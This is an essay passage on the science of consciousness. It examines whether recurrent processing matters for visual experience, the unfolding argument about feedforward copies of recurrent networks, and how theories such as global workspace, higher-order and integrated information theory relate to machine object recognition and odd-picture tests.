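Experiments with unseen stimuli test the LEARN-property more directly. Lamme acknowledges many reports of unconscious perceptual learning. In a 2003 study he cites, Aaron Seitz and Takeo Watanabe asked people to pick out letters while dots drifted in the background, with too few dots moving together for people to see a direction. One direction always accompanied the target letters. Afterwards, people were more sensitive to that direction but not to the others. In a 2009 study he also cites, Seitz, Dongho Kim and Watanabe used continuous flash suppression to hide striped patterns from thirsty participants, and paired one orientation with drops of water. The participants later became better at judging patterns with that orientation.

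Lamme asks whether people in such experiments had no experience of the stimuli, or only failed to attend to them or report them. The question is reasonable for the drifting dots, because people were busy with the letters and, on his view, might have experienced the motion without having access to it. It is less convincing as a reply to the 2009 experiment, because Lamme groups flash suppression with masking as a method that prevents experience and not just attention. He could still say that the suppression was incomplete, which is a common problem in such studies.

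If the 2009 result is sound, people can learn something about a stimulus they never consciously see, so not all perceptual learning requires conscious experience. But the participants learned something simple. Neurons in V1 are already selective for orientation, so the participants may only have strengthened responses they already had. The LEARN-property is about representations that require consciousness, such as a figure that emerges only when the brain combines many elements, and nobody in these experiments learned to see a new kind of figure.

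Mooney images would allow a better test. Experimenters could show people the original photographs either clearly or masked, then measure how well they recognise the black-and-white versions. If conscious vision drives this kind of learning, the masked photographs should help very little, even when the brain has registered what category of thing they show. But a mask also cuts visual processing short, so this result would not show that the lost experience was responsible. For now, the LEARN-property remains only a possible contributing function, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that conscious vision helps people to organise a scene.

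## What recurrence gains if a feedforward network can compute the same result

People seem to rely on recurrent processing to pick out camouflaged animals and other difficult figures, but feedforward networks can learn to do this too. This is possible because, mathematically, a larger feedforward network can compute whatever a recurrent network computes in a fixed number of steps. Some researchers conclude from this that no experiment could show that recurrence matters for consciousness. The same fact raises the question of why brains have so many recurrent connections.

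### Unrolling a network

The simplest recurrent network is a single unit that adds half of its own previous activity to its input:

$$h_t = x + 0.5\,h_{t-1}$$

Here $x$ is the input and $h_t$ is the unit's activity after step $t$. If the input stays at 1 and the activity starts at 0, the activity is 1 after the first step, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, with each value replacing the one before.

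A chain of three units can compute the same result. The first unit receives only the input, so its activity is 1. The second receives the input plus half the activity of the first, which makes 1.5. The third receives the input plus half the activity of the second, which makes 1.75. Signals only travel forwards, and no unit revises its activity. Replacing repeated steps with a longer chain is called unrolling.

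It works for larger networks too. Suppose $h_t$ is now a list of the activities of all the units, *U* contains the strengths of the connections from the input, *W* contains the strengths of the connections between units, and *f* is a fixed function that each unit applies to its total input. Then

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x)$$

and three steps from the starting state $h_0$ give

$$h_3 = f\big(W f(W f(W h_0 + U x) + U x) + U x\big)$$

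The recurrent network uses the same connections *W* three times, whereas the unrolled network has a separate copy of them for each *W* in the formula.

Copying the network for each step makes it much larger. If each of 1,000 units connects to every unit, including itself, the recurrent network has one million connections, which it reuses at every step. To reproduce 10 steps, the feedforward version needs one layer of units for the starting state and one for the state after each step, or 11,000 units in all. It also needs a separate set of one million connections between each layer and the next, for a total of ten million. It is no faster, because signals still pass through ten stages. Its one advantage is that each layer is free after a single step, so the network can start on a new image before it has finished the previous one.

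Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, point out that the equivalence covers only recurrent networks that finish in a finite number of steps. An exact feedforward copy needs another layer for each step. If a recurrent network keeps updating its estimate of a moving object's position for as long as the object is in view, a feedforward network with a fixed number of layers can only approximate it, using a limited stretch of the past.

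Brain activity also changes continuously, so a feedforward copy would have to approximate it by a series of small steps, and smaller steps require more layers. *Time consciousness* suggests that the assumption of discrete moments is central to the dispute over what unrolling means for consciousness. The copy must also include everything else that changes during the run. If connections between neurons change, each layer also has to represent their strengths, which makes the copy larger still.

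A feedforward network can also approximate a recurrent network's input-output function without copying its steps, provided the function is continuous and the inputs are bounded. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some feedforward network with enough units can come as close to such a function as one likes. But that network may need an enormous number of units, and training may never find it.

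### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use these results against what they call causal structure theories, which identify consciousness with a particular way in which the parts of a system affect one another. Their main targets are recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, based on what people report about their experiences.
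2. For any recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

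Doerig and colleagues conclude that recurrent processing theory is either false or outside science. If its supporters accept that the feedforward copy of a conscious system could be conscious, they concede that the theory is false. If they insist that the copy is unconscious, no experiment could show that they are right.

They illustrate the argument by imagining that surgeons replace the parts of a person's brain that process sound with a feedforward device. The device receives and sends the same signals as the parts it replaced, so the rest of the brain cannot register any difference. The person still describes the sound of the rain as music, but a theory that requires recurrence for conscious hearing implies that the person no longer experiences that sound.

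Lamme's figure-ground experiments have the same problem. A feedforward copy of a person would report seeing the textured square exactly when the person does. Stimulating the brain directly would not help, because Doerig and colleagues count the current from an electrode as another input.

The argument is right that if the same behaviour can occur with or without recurrence, behaviour alone cannot show that recurrence matters for consciousness. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, give an example with a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feedforward chain. The two respond to inputs with exactly the same probabilities after a chosen delay, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. But recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording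 all four takes about four trials.

So it can be easy to find out whether a system is recurrent. Whether recurrence has anything to do with experience depends entirely on the fourth premise. Lamme can compare cases in which the same person reports seeing something with cases in which they report seeing nothing, and find that recurrent activity differs between them. He therefore doesn't have to assume in advance that recurrence indicates consciousness. Doctors similarly validate a blood test by comparing people with and without symptoms, and can then use it on someone who has no symptoms yet.

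However, a test validated on people may not work on a very different kind of system. In people, recurrence always occurs with the functions it performs, so comparing seen and unseen pictures cannot show whether the recurrence or the functions matter for experience. A feedforward copy would have the functions without the recurrence. Doerig and colleagues conclude that consciousness has to be explained by "what it does, and not how it does it". A more cautious conclusion is that Lamme's evidence supports a claim about human brains, but not step 2, which requires a claim about all systems.

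Doerig and colleagues think that other theories, such as global workspace theory, escape the dilemma. Global workspace theory requires a system to broadcast information, making it widely available. They argue that a feedforward network can do this by copying information from layer to layer, so that other networks can read it at any stage. Usher, Negro and colleagues reply in *When philosophical nuance matters* that the same reasoning would also exclude such functionalist theories. An enormous table that listed a response to every possible history of inputs would behave like a person without broadcasting anything. If identical behaviour is a reason to reject theories about wiring, it is also a reason to reject theories about what happens between input and output. Usher and colleagues therefore find the argument too restrictive and recommend testing theories on human beings, with evidence from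 the brain as well as from behaviour and experience.

### Mechanisms and functional equivalence

In 2020 Doerig, Schurger and Herzog made the unfolding argument part of a set of "hard criteria" for judging theories of consciousness. Johannes Fahrenfort and Simon van Gaal replied in *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021) that most of these criteria are not neutral between theories, because the criteria concern whether two systems are functionally equivalent. They argue that theories such as Lamme's propose mechanisms, and so should be judged by how well those mechanisms explain the evidence.

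Recurrence could be the mechanism of human visual experience even if a feedforward system could produce the same reports. Similarly, a quartz clock shows the same time as a pendulum clock, but its existence does not refute the usual account of how a pendulum clock works.

The comparison with a quartz clock is imperfect because we can observe that the clock tells the time, but not whether the feedforward copy has experiences. The copy might produce experience through a second mechanism, or it might have no experience at all. Fahrenfort and van Gaal's reply therefore defends recurrence as an explanation of human vision, but it does not support the claim that experience requires recurrence in every possible system.

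Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2021) write in *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* that the most heated dispute with their critics was over first-person data. Some critics think people's experiences provide information that their reports do not contain. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that science relies on measurement and that one can measure experience only indirectly, for instance through reports or brain activity.

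Herzog and colleagues also raise another objection, mainly to integrated information theory. If a system without experience could give all the same reports, then experience seems to have no causal power, and people's reports of their own experiences can't be trusted. But the theory is based on those reports. They call this position "dissociative epiphenomenalism".

The charge that experience is idle does not follow, at least for recurrent processing theory. Suppose that experience is recurrent processing and that this processing helps cause a person's report. A feedforward copy can produce the same report through other causes, but the person's experience still helps cause theirs. Similarly, the water in Block's hydraulic computer helps produce its output even though an electrical computer can produce the same output without water. The worry about whether reports can be trusted is harder to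 dismiss. If two systems give the same reports and only one of them is right, we cannot tell which from the reports. A supporter of the theory can reasonably start from the fact that people are conscious, but this does not provide a way to check whether the copy is conscious too.

### Fewer parts and adjustable time

Doerig and colleagues attribute the brain's recurrence to the need to fit its processing inside a skull. A feedforward network usually needs many more neurons than a recurrent one to compute the same function. If each step took 10 milliseconds, half a second of recurrent processing would take 50 steps, and the feedforward version would need 50 copies of every connection involved.

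Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte explain the savings more fully. Neurons and the fibres between them take up space and use energy. The strength of each connection also has to come from the animal's genes or its limited experience, so having fewer connections may make development and learning easier. They distinguish recurrent networks that remain practical when unrolled into feedforward ones from those that become too large to build. A brain that relies on the second kind could not have used the feedforward version instead.

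Reusing connections only helps if the same operation is worth repeating. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's example is finding a long contour in an image. An image has far too many possible contours for each to have its own detector, but in all of them, neighbouring edges that roughly line up probably belong together. A network can apply this simple local rule repeatedly, joining the clearest pairs first and using them as context for the doubtful ones. Some other tasks offer less to repeat. Doerig and colleagues note that recurrent networks are usually more efficient, but that feedforward convolutional networks are more efficient at image recognition.

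Recurrence also lets a system adjust how long it works on each image. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a model by Courtney Spoerer and colleagues that stops as soon as it is confident enough. The model assigns a probability $p_i$ to each category *i* and measures its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the model assigns equal probability to a cat and a dog, the entropy is 1 bit. If it assigns 90% to the cat and 10% to the dog, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. The model keeps running until the entropy falls below a threshold, so it finishes many images quickly and takes longer on hard ones. A lower threshold makes it slower and more accurate.

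Spoerer and colleagues compared this model with three feedforward networks of different sizes. When they set the threshold so that the recurrent model used as much computation on average as one of these networks, the two were about equally accurate. The advantage of recurrence was that a single network could match each of the three and vary its computation to suit the image. Engineers can achieve some of this flexibility without recurrence by taking a deep feedforward network's answer from an early layer when the image is easy, but the network still needs all its later layers for hard images.

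An animal benefits from being able to vary how long it spends on recognition, because a quick guess is sometimes better than a slow, accurate answer. This flexibility also fits the finding that people with unlimited time recognise photographs they cannot recognise at a glance, although they can use the extra time in other ways, such as moving their eyes.

### Masked and hidden objects

If people use recurrence for difficult images, interrupting it should make them worse at recognising objects. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, briefly showed people 24 pictures of everyday objects. A changing mask followed each picture after a gap of either 17 milliseconds, meant to disrupt recurrent processing, or 600 milliseconds, meant to leave it intact. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the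 scalps of 31 people and scanned the brains of 27.

In the scalp-recording experiment, people chose correctly between two answers 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one. Classifiers identified the picture from brain activity about equally well in both conditions at first, but from about 110 milliseconds onwards they did better when the mask came late. After about 120 milliseconds, a classifier trained on one condition did much worse on the other, which suggests that the brain represented the objects differently in the two conditions. In the lateral occipital complex, a region important for recognising objects, recurrence made activity less like the middle layers of AlexNet and more like its later layers, which respond to more complex features.

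These results suggest that recurrence changes how the brain represents even objects in plain view, but that people can do much of this task without most of that recurrence, since 79% is well above chance. However, Xie and colleagues assume that an early mask spares the feedforward sweep. If the mask also cuts short early visual areas' responses to the picture, some of the difference comes from weaker input. The tasks also measured how well people recognised the pictures, not whether they experienced them.

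Recognizing objects partly hidden behind others should depend more on recurrence than recognizing fully visible ones. Object-selective brain responses appear about 50 to 100 milliseconds later when the object is partly hidden, and masks impair recognition of partly hidden objects more than of fully visible ones. In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) used artificial networks to find out what the extra processing might do. They placed small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags on top of one another, so that the front object hid between 50% and 75% of the one behind. They then trained networks with 23 different designs, mainly to identify both objects.

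Recurrent networks did better than feedforward ones with the same number of layers. But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did better than most of the recurrent networks and nearly as well as the best. The number of adjustable connections predicted accuracy poorly. Computational depth, the number of successive transformations between input and output, mattered more. An ordinary feedforward network gets its depth from its layers, while a recurrent network can add depth by running for more steps.

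Unlike the feedforward networks, the recurrent networks identified the front object first and used the result to interpret the one behind, a method called explaining away. If a bag covers half of a boot, for instance, the bag accounts for the missing half, so there is no need to suppose that the boot is an unusual shape. Kang and colleagues did not train the networks to do this. They also found signs of it in an experiment with people.

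A feedforward network can still explain away, since unrolling one of the recurrent networks would produce a feedforward network that does so. But the feedforward networks did not learn this method in training, so recurrence may make some solutions easier to find, as well as reduce the resources needed to build them.

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, found even less that was special about recurrence. They tested 15 networks and 231 people, excluding 13 of the people for poor performance. The pictures, shown for 50 milliseconds, contained objects that were partly hidden, surrounded by clutter, or altered in other ways that earlier work had linked to recurrence. Larger networks were more accurate whether or not they were recurrent, even on the difficult pictures. They were also more like people in which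 alterations were hard for them. But among the recurrent networks, the larger ones were less like people in which objects they confused with each other.

These studies suggest that difficult images need more stages of processing, which either extra layers or extra recurrent steps can provide. A brain has only a few visual areas in sequence, so it has to get many of these stages from recurrent steps, while an engineer with a large computer can add layers instead.

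### Residual networks

Some of the best-known feedforward recognisers closely resemble unrolled recurrent networks. ResNet, for example, is a residual network. Each of its blocks computes a correction and adds it to what it received:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the list of activities that enters block *k*, and $F_k$ is the correction that the block computes. If every block computed its correction in the same way, the network would be an unrolled recurrent network that repeatedly refines one representation. Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio trained residual networks under this restriction, and Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte report that these networks performed about as well as ordinary ones despite having far fewer parameters.

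*A Critical Test of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) examines whether residual networks can predict brain signals that researchers attribute to recurrence. Sixty-two people categorised masked and unmasked objects while researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Fifty residual networks did the same task, ten at each of five depths from 4 to 34 layers. Brain activity differed between masked and unmasked trials from about 98 milliseconds, and all the networks captured some of this difference. After that point, deeper networks predicted brain activity better than shallow ones. Their advantage was greatest at about 200 milliseconds and appeared only on unmasked trials.

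A late signal that disappears under masking is therefore not enough to prove recurrence, because a deep feedforward network can predict part of it. This casts little doubt on recurrence in the brain, because anatomy and experiments that removed higher visual areas provide separate evidence for it. It is a bigger problem for the term "feedforward", because a residual network might already have what recurrent processing theory requires.

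If the theory is about physical connections, a residual network has no recurrence and therefore no experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes another reading, on which recurrence is a feature of the algorithm and needs no particular physical arrangement. An exact unrolled copy of a recurrent network could then be as conscious as the original. This reading would protect the theory from the unfolding argument, but it would also undermine the argument from feedforward recognition, because step 2 would no longer imply that every feedforward recogniser lacks experience. An ordinary residual network would be a borderline case, because it repeatedly updates a running total but applies a different operation at each step.

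Usher and colleagues object that the algorithmic level is not well defined in general. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) offers a more concrete distinction. A recurrent system repeatedly overwrites the same registers, while an unrolled one computes each node only once. Both produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but their mechanisms differ. Even this distinction is hard to apply to ordinary computers, which often reuse the same memory for successive layers of a feedforward network. Lamme's theory is about signals that return to the areas they came from, so the physical reading of recurrence is closer to it. Anyone who uses the theory to deny that feedforward networks have experience has to adopt that reading and face the unfolding argument's challenge.

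### Evolution with only a few parts

If recurrence saves parts, evolution should favour it when parts are scarce and the task is hard. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues tested a related prediction in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), using simulated creatures called animats. Each had a brain with two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements. Blocks fell diagonally, and the animat had to move sideways to catch some sizes and avoid others. Its sensors registered only whether a block was directly above them, so it had to remember earlier readings to work out which way the block was moving.

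Evolution started with 100 animats whose brains had no connections. A program tested each animat on 128 blocks, favoured the more successful as parents and randomly altered the genes of their offspring. The researchers ran this process for 60,000 generations and repeated the whole run 50 times for each of four tasks. They measured how integrated the brains were, using a quantity from integrated information theory. A brain counted as integrated only if different elements affected one another in both directions.

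| Task | Catch sizes | Avoid sizes | Best score without integration | Best score with integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 96.1% | 100% (temporarily) |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 89.8% | 97.7% |

In the first task, 13 of the 50 runs ended with a perfect animat, and six of those 13 had integrated brains. The second task required more memory because no single sensor reading could distinguish the two sizes, and 16 of its 22 perfect animats had integrated brains. In the fourth task, which required the most memory, all eight animats that scored above 90% had integrated brains. When the researchers disabled one sensor in the first task, the animats had to rely more on memory and evolved more integrated brains. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*,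 attribute the advantage to integrated brains fitting more mechanisms into the same elements and connections.

This result depends on the limit on parts. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a brain without integration could in principle solve any of the tasks if it had enough elements and time steps. Many of the brains without integration also had elements that fed back to themselves, a simple form of recurrence that they used as memory, so the experiment does not strictly compare recurrent with feedforward brains. It shows that feedback between elements can help when a small brain has to remember a sequence. Recognising a still photograph doesn't require remembering a sequence, so the result is a better guide to why animals have recurrent brains than to why they might use recurrence to recognise objects.

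### Advantages of recurrence and advantages of experience

Albantakis and colleagues suggest that their result could help explain why consciousness evolved. This assumes that consciousness accompanies integration. The simulation is about circuits, and whether an advantage of recurrent circuits is also an advantage of experience depends on how circuits and experience are related.

If visual experience is identical with recurrent processing among visual areas, the advantages of recurrence are also advantages of experience. Experience would then help a small brain recognise hidden objects that would otherwise require a much larger one. A person whose visual cortex had been replaced by an unrolled copy would recognise everything just as well without any visual experience, but the copy would have to be far larger. On this view, experience has a contributing function even though no visual task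 strictly requires it. This would also explain why brains did not evolve to rely on the unconscious route alone, since that route would take too many neurons for difficult images.

If experience merely accompanies recurrent processing, it may not share the advantages of recurrence, because selection for compact brains could have produced experience even if experience was never useful. Doerig and colleagues suggest a third relation, in which recurrence goes with consciousness in people because it goes with neural information processing in general, which varies with whether a person is conscious. On their view, consciousness depends on the functions the brain performs, so any advantage of experience would come from those functions and not from compact wiring.

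Identifying experience with recurrence also needs a qualification. Recurrence occurs throughout the brain, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that this includes circuits that researchers do not associate with consciousness. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) give the knee-jerk reflex as an example of an unconscious process that runs in a loop. The reflex does not refute Lamme's theory, which concerns recurrence among visual areas, but it does show that recurrence can have benefits that do not come from experience. Someone who recognises a boot behind a bag might be relying on the kind of recurrence that constitutes experience or on some other kind. Masking cannot easily reveal which kind it is, because masks may disrupt both. It would be more informative to find people who recognise hidden objects better when they have more processing time but still report no experience of the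 objects. If their reports were accurate, the extra processing would be helping without experience.

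## Theories that tie consciousness to a functional advantage

Most leading theories of consciousness attribute some advantage to it, but hardly any equate that advantage with the ability to name the object in a photograph. The success of feedforward networks at this task therefore doesn't refute these theories. Whether it supports them depends partly on when their supporters decided that recognition could happen unconsciously. If they decided this only after the networks succeeded, they were fitting the theory to the result.

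### Global availability and self-monitoring

*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) uses a car's fuel light to explain global availability, the central idea of global workspace theory. When the light comes on, nothing else in the car changes. The engine burns fuel as before, and the car passes petrol stations even if its navigation system has them on the map. But a driver who notices the light can look for a petrol station, tell a passenger, or remember the problem an hour later.

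On this theory, the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and an animal needs a way to pool their results, settle on one interpretation and stick to one plan. For example, a thirsty elephant can walk straight to a water hole up to 50 km away. Dehaene and colleagues think that a bacterium can get by with competing, uncoordinated responses, but that these fail when an animal has to keep a goal in mind or resist a short-term urge.

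They also use "consciousness" for self-monitoring, which includes estimating how likely one is to be right and noticing one's own mistakes. In one experiment they describe, eighteen-month-olds pointed to the box where they thought a toy was hidden. The children searched longer when they had chosen correctly and asked a parent for help mostly when they were likely to be wrong. Self-monitoring can occur without global availability, as when typists slow down after some mistakes that they have not consciously noticed.

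Dehaene and colleagues class everything else the brain does as unconscious, including recognizing faces and speech. They think feedforward networks perform much the same computations as these unconscious processes. Part of their evidence comes from an experiment in which a masked face appeared for 50 milliseconds before a visible one. The brain processed the visible face more easily when both faces belonged to the same person, even if the pictures showed different views. Like other priming effects, this falls far short of being able to say who the unseen person was.

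Although the article appeared five years after AlexNet, Dehaene and colleagues probably had reasons other than the success of machines for classing recognition as unconscious. Bernard Baars published the workspace theory in 1988, and the evidence the article cites for unconscious recognition of words and faces includes experiments from 2001 and a review from 2007. But nobody could have predicted the success of feedforward networks from the theory, because it does not specify how the unconscious processors work or whether engineers could copy them.

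The article also came close to making a prediction. It classed as unconscious some computations that were still difficult for software in 2017, such as converting speech to text. If the brain can do these things without a workspace, machines should be able to as well. Software now routinely converts speech to text, which supports the theory slightly, but no more than it supports recurrent processing theory, which also allows a good deal of unconscious processing.

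The riskier claim is that only conscious information can pass through a series of operations, such as multiplying 3 by 4 and then adding 2. But a series of operations cannot require consciousness, because a pocket calculator can carry one out. A workspace theorist would say that the calculator's designers fixed how results pass from one operation to the next, whereas a person can use almost any result in almost any further operation. The distinction is fair, but current chat models also combine operations in ways that nobody programmed individually. However, these models are not feedforward recognisers, and a workspace theorist could accept that they have something like a workspace.

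In a letter, *Conscious machines* (2018), Olivia Carter and six colleagues, including Lamme, Block and Koch, argued that many AI systems already broadcast a winning representation and estimate their own confidence, so if these abilities strongly indicated consciousness, some machines would already be conscious. They also argued that neither ability is necessary or sufficient for experience. Dehaene and colleagues replied that this begs the question, since experience may consist in nothing more than such processing. They added that machines may become conscious if engineers implement both abilities "jointly and correctly". However, they could always say that a particular machine's designers had not implemented the abilities correctly.

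### Higher-order theories and Rosenthal's doubt

A driver may brake at a red light without being conscious of seeing it. According to higher-order theories, seeing the light consciously requires a further representation, such as the thought that one is seeing a red light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes this representation as either a thought about the visual state or a perception of it.

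This makes it hard to see what consciousness adds. The first state already represents the light and can make the driver brake. David Rosenthal (2008), a leading defender of the theory, accepts this consequence in *Consciousness and its function*. Perceiving helps animals deal with their surroundings, and thinking helps them decide what to do in new circumstances, but Rosenthal thinks that perceptions and thoughts would be about as useful if they were not conscious.

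If Rosenthal is right, one would expect a feedforward recogniser to work. His article came out four years before AlexNet, so the theory was not fitted to a known result, which counts in its favour. Still, the networks' success offers little support for a claim about people, which Rosenthal bases on the structure of the theory and on evidence of unconscious perception in humans.

Edmund Rolls wrote in 2020 that the philosopher Peter Carruthers can identify no useful function for phenomenal consciousness. Rolls thinks one should start by asking what computation a brain process performs, and he proposes that phenomenal consciousness accompanies thoughts about one's own chains of thought. Such thoughts would help one find the faulty step when a plan with many steps fails. An object recogniser makes no plans, so its success doesn't count against this proposal.

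The self-monitoring that Dehaene and colleagues describe is closely related to higher-order representation. When a recogniser gives "dog" a score of 97%, the score is about the picture, and the recogniser may score wrong answers just as highly. Engineers can train a second network to predict when the first will be wrong, and both networks may be feedforward. A simple version of the higher-order theory has the awkward implication that this pair is at least a candidate for consciousness, because it has a visual state and a representation of how reliable that state is.

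Higher-order theories and recurrent processing theory can therefore both imply that an ordinary recogniser experiences nothing, but for different reasons. On a higher-order theory, the recogniser is unconscious because it lacks a representation of its own states, regardless of the direction of its signals. Step 2 of the argument, that there is no visual experience without recurrence, would then be false even though the recogniser was unconscious.

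### Integrated information

Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a property of a system's internal causes and effects. Its measure of this property, Φ (phi), is roughly the amount of information that a whole system contains beyond what its parts contain separately. Calculating Φ requires finding the way of dividing the system that would make the least difference to it.

Suppose that signals pass from A to B to C and never return. Cutting every connection from B and C back to A changes nothing, because there are none, so Φ is zero. Any purely feedforward system can be divided this way, however large it is. Under integrated information theory, therefore, no feedforward recogniser has experience, whether it identifies 1,000 kinds of object perfectly or fails on all of them, and the recognisers' accuracy is no evidence for or against the theory.

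Integrated information theory can give consciousness a function only indirectly, through the added claim that integrated systems do some things better in practice. For example, simulated creatures evolved more integrated brains when their tasks were harder. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi had earlier made a bolder claim of this kind about photographs.

### What's wrong with this picture?

In *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), Koch and Tononi suggested that a new kind of Turing test might identify a conscious machine. Their article *A Test for Consciousness* (Scientific American, June 2011) gives the details. The machine has to say what is wrong with a picture that shows, for example, a potted plant where the keyboard should be, an ice-skater on a living-room rug or a transparent cow. In another version, the examiner blacks out the middle third of several photographs and shuffles the remaining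 left and right sides so that only one pair still belongs together. The machine has to find that pair.

Koch and Tononi argued that recognising one kind of thing takes specialised knowledge, but judging whether a whole scene makes sense takes knowledge of how countless things go together. They thought nobody could build enough separate modules to cover every possible oddity, whereas a highly integrated machine would detect an oddity because it conflicted with the rest of its knowledge. They predicted that such machines would easily pass a test of spotting what was wrong with a scene, and would be conscious. In a companion column, *Testing for Consciousness in Machines*, they allowed that dedicated modules might beat one version of the test, but not many versions. *Scientific American* also ran a competition for readers, and *Meet the Winners of Scientific American's Great Consciousness Contest*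 stated that only a fully conscious machine could work out that something was not right.

The test never fitted the theory very well. If Φ depends on wiring and not on behaviour, a feedforward system with a Φ of zero could in principle pass. Koch and Tononi also had to assume that no such system would pass in practice.

Liad Mudrik's flash suppression experiment also posed a problem, because odd scenes became visible about a seventh of a second sooner than ordinary ones. Later in 2011, Koch acknowledged in *Probing the Unconscious Mind* that this was puzzling and suggested that the suppression might not have completely blocked conscious access.

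Researchers have since built large collections of odd pictures for testing AI. One of them, WHOOPS!, includes a picture of a candle burning in a sealed jar. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) explains that recognizing what is odd about it requires knowing that a flame needs oxygen. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on 204 pictures from WHOOPS! and 824 from a new collection, WEIRD. Each collection mixes odd pictures with normal ones, and guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

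| Percentage correct | WHOOPS! | WEIRD |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o (chat model) | 79.9 | 81.6 |
| SigLIP, without extra training | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| SigLIP, trained on labelled odd and normal pictures | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| LLaVA, read from its internal activity | 69.1 | 85.3 |

SigLIP is a feedforward network, the same kind that did well on objects in unusual poses. It was at chance before the extra training. Afterwards it nearly matched people on WEIRD but remained 19 points behind them on WHOOPS!. LLaVA is a chat model, but for the last row Rykov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity the picture produced in one of its layers, instead of having it write an answer, so this score also reflects a single forward pass.

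The networks may have learned to detect an irrelevant quirk of the odd pictures, all of which came from image generators. Rykov and colleagues therefore trained the LLaVA classifier on each collection and tested it on the other. It got 75.0% right on WHOOPS! and 79.6% on WEIRD, so whatever it had learned was not specific to one collection. But examples from WHOOPS! were used to generate ideas for WEIRD, and the two probably share many kinds of oddity.

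*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that most models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini, were fairly accurate when an object clashed with its setting, like the potted plant. They did worse with strange attributes and sizes, which would include Koch and Tononi's transparent cow and their giant banana beside a petrol station. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) reports that people scored between 80% and 87% on its task, depending on the kind of scene, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 14% and 21%. Guessing would give about 8%.

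These are not the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores don't reliably show what machines cannot do. The wording of the question also matters, because asking what is wrong reveals that something is wrong. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) therefore uses neutral questions and includes the common-sense answer among the wrong choices, which makes it harder to answer correctly without looking closely.

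Koch and Tononi deserve credit for saying in advance what would count as success. Machines have now succeeded on many of the pictures they had in mind, and a single forward pass is enough for a good part of that success. Either those machines are conscious or spotting what is wrong in such pictures does not require consciousness. Integrated information theory implies the second for feedforward systems, because it holds that none of them are conscious. The summary of a later talk by Koch, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, adds that human-level consciousness needs neuromorphic computers, whose circuits resemble those of the brain. By that standard, a model on ordinary chips would lack human-level consciousness however well it explained the pictures. All this leaves integrated information theory intact but refutes the claim that only conscious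 machines can judge whether a scene makes sense.

### Learning, feelings and social life

Evolutionary proposals start from animals and mostly concern abilities that recognisers don't have. For instance, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect basic consciousness with unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of sights, sounds and smells, or a new action of its own, leads to something good or bad, and can build on what it has learned to learn more. In Fitch and colleagues' summary of this view, the ability combines several senses, memory, agency and a sense of what is good or bad. It arose during the Cambrian period and is now present in all vertebrates, some arthropods, and cephalopods such as the octopus.

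A trained recogniser has fixed connections and nothing to gain or lose, so its success does not test Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposal that unlimited associative learning is a marker of consciousness. A machine that really had this ability would be a better test. Ginsburg and Jablonka would have to accept that the machine was conscious or explain why the marker works only for living things.

The other proposals in the 2025 theme issue edited by Fitch, Allen and Roskies vary widely. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch suggest that pleasant and unpleasant feelings act as a common currency for weighing different needs. A hermit crab weighs its options flexibly when deciding whether to fight for a new shell, whereas a nematode worm makes much more rigid trade-offs, which Brown and Birch think require no experience. Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller propose that experience evolved further because it helped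 animals coordinate with their group. Jonathan Crystal argues that rats relive past events, which would let them use information that had not seemed important at the time.

Nicholas Humphrey studied Helen, a monkey who had lost her visual cortex but still learned to guide much of her behaviour by sight. He concluded that a good deal of visual processing can happen without experience, and that experience makes what we perceive matter to us. If he is right, we should expect accurate recognition without experience, and feedforward networks add little to what Helen's behaviour had already suggested.

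Colin Klein and Andrew Barron exclude feedforward networks for a different reason. They tie consciousness to how an animal compares the expected values of its possible actions and updates those values from experience. They think a system could move about and choose actions without being conscious, because it matters how the system does these things. The recogniser's accuracy again has no bearing on whether it counts as conscious.

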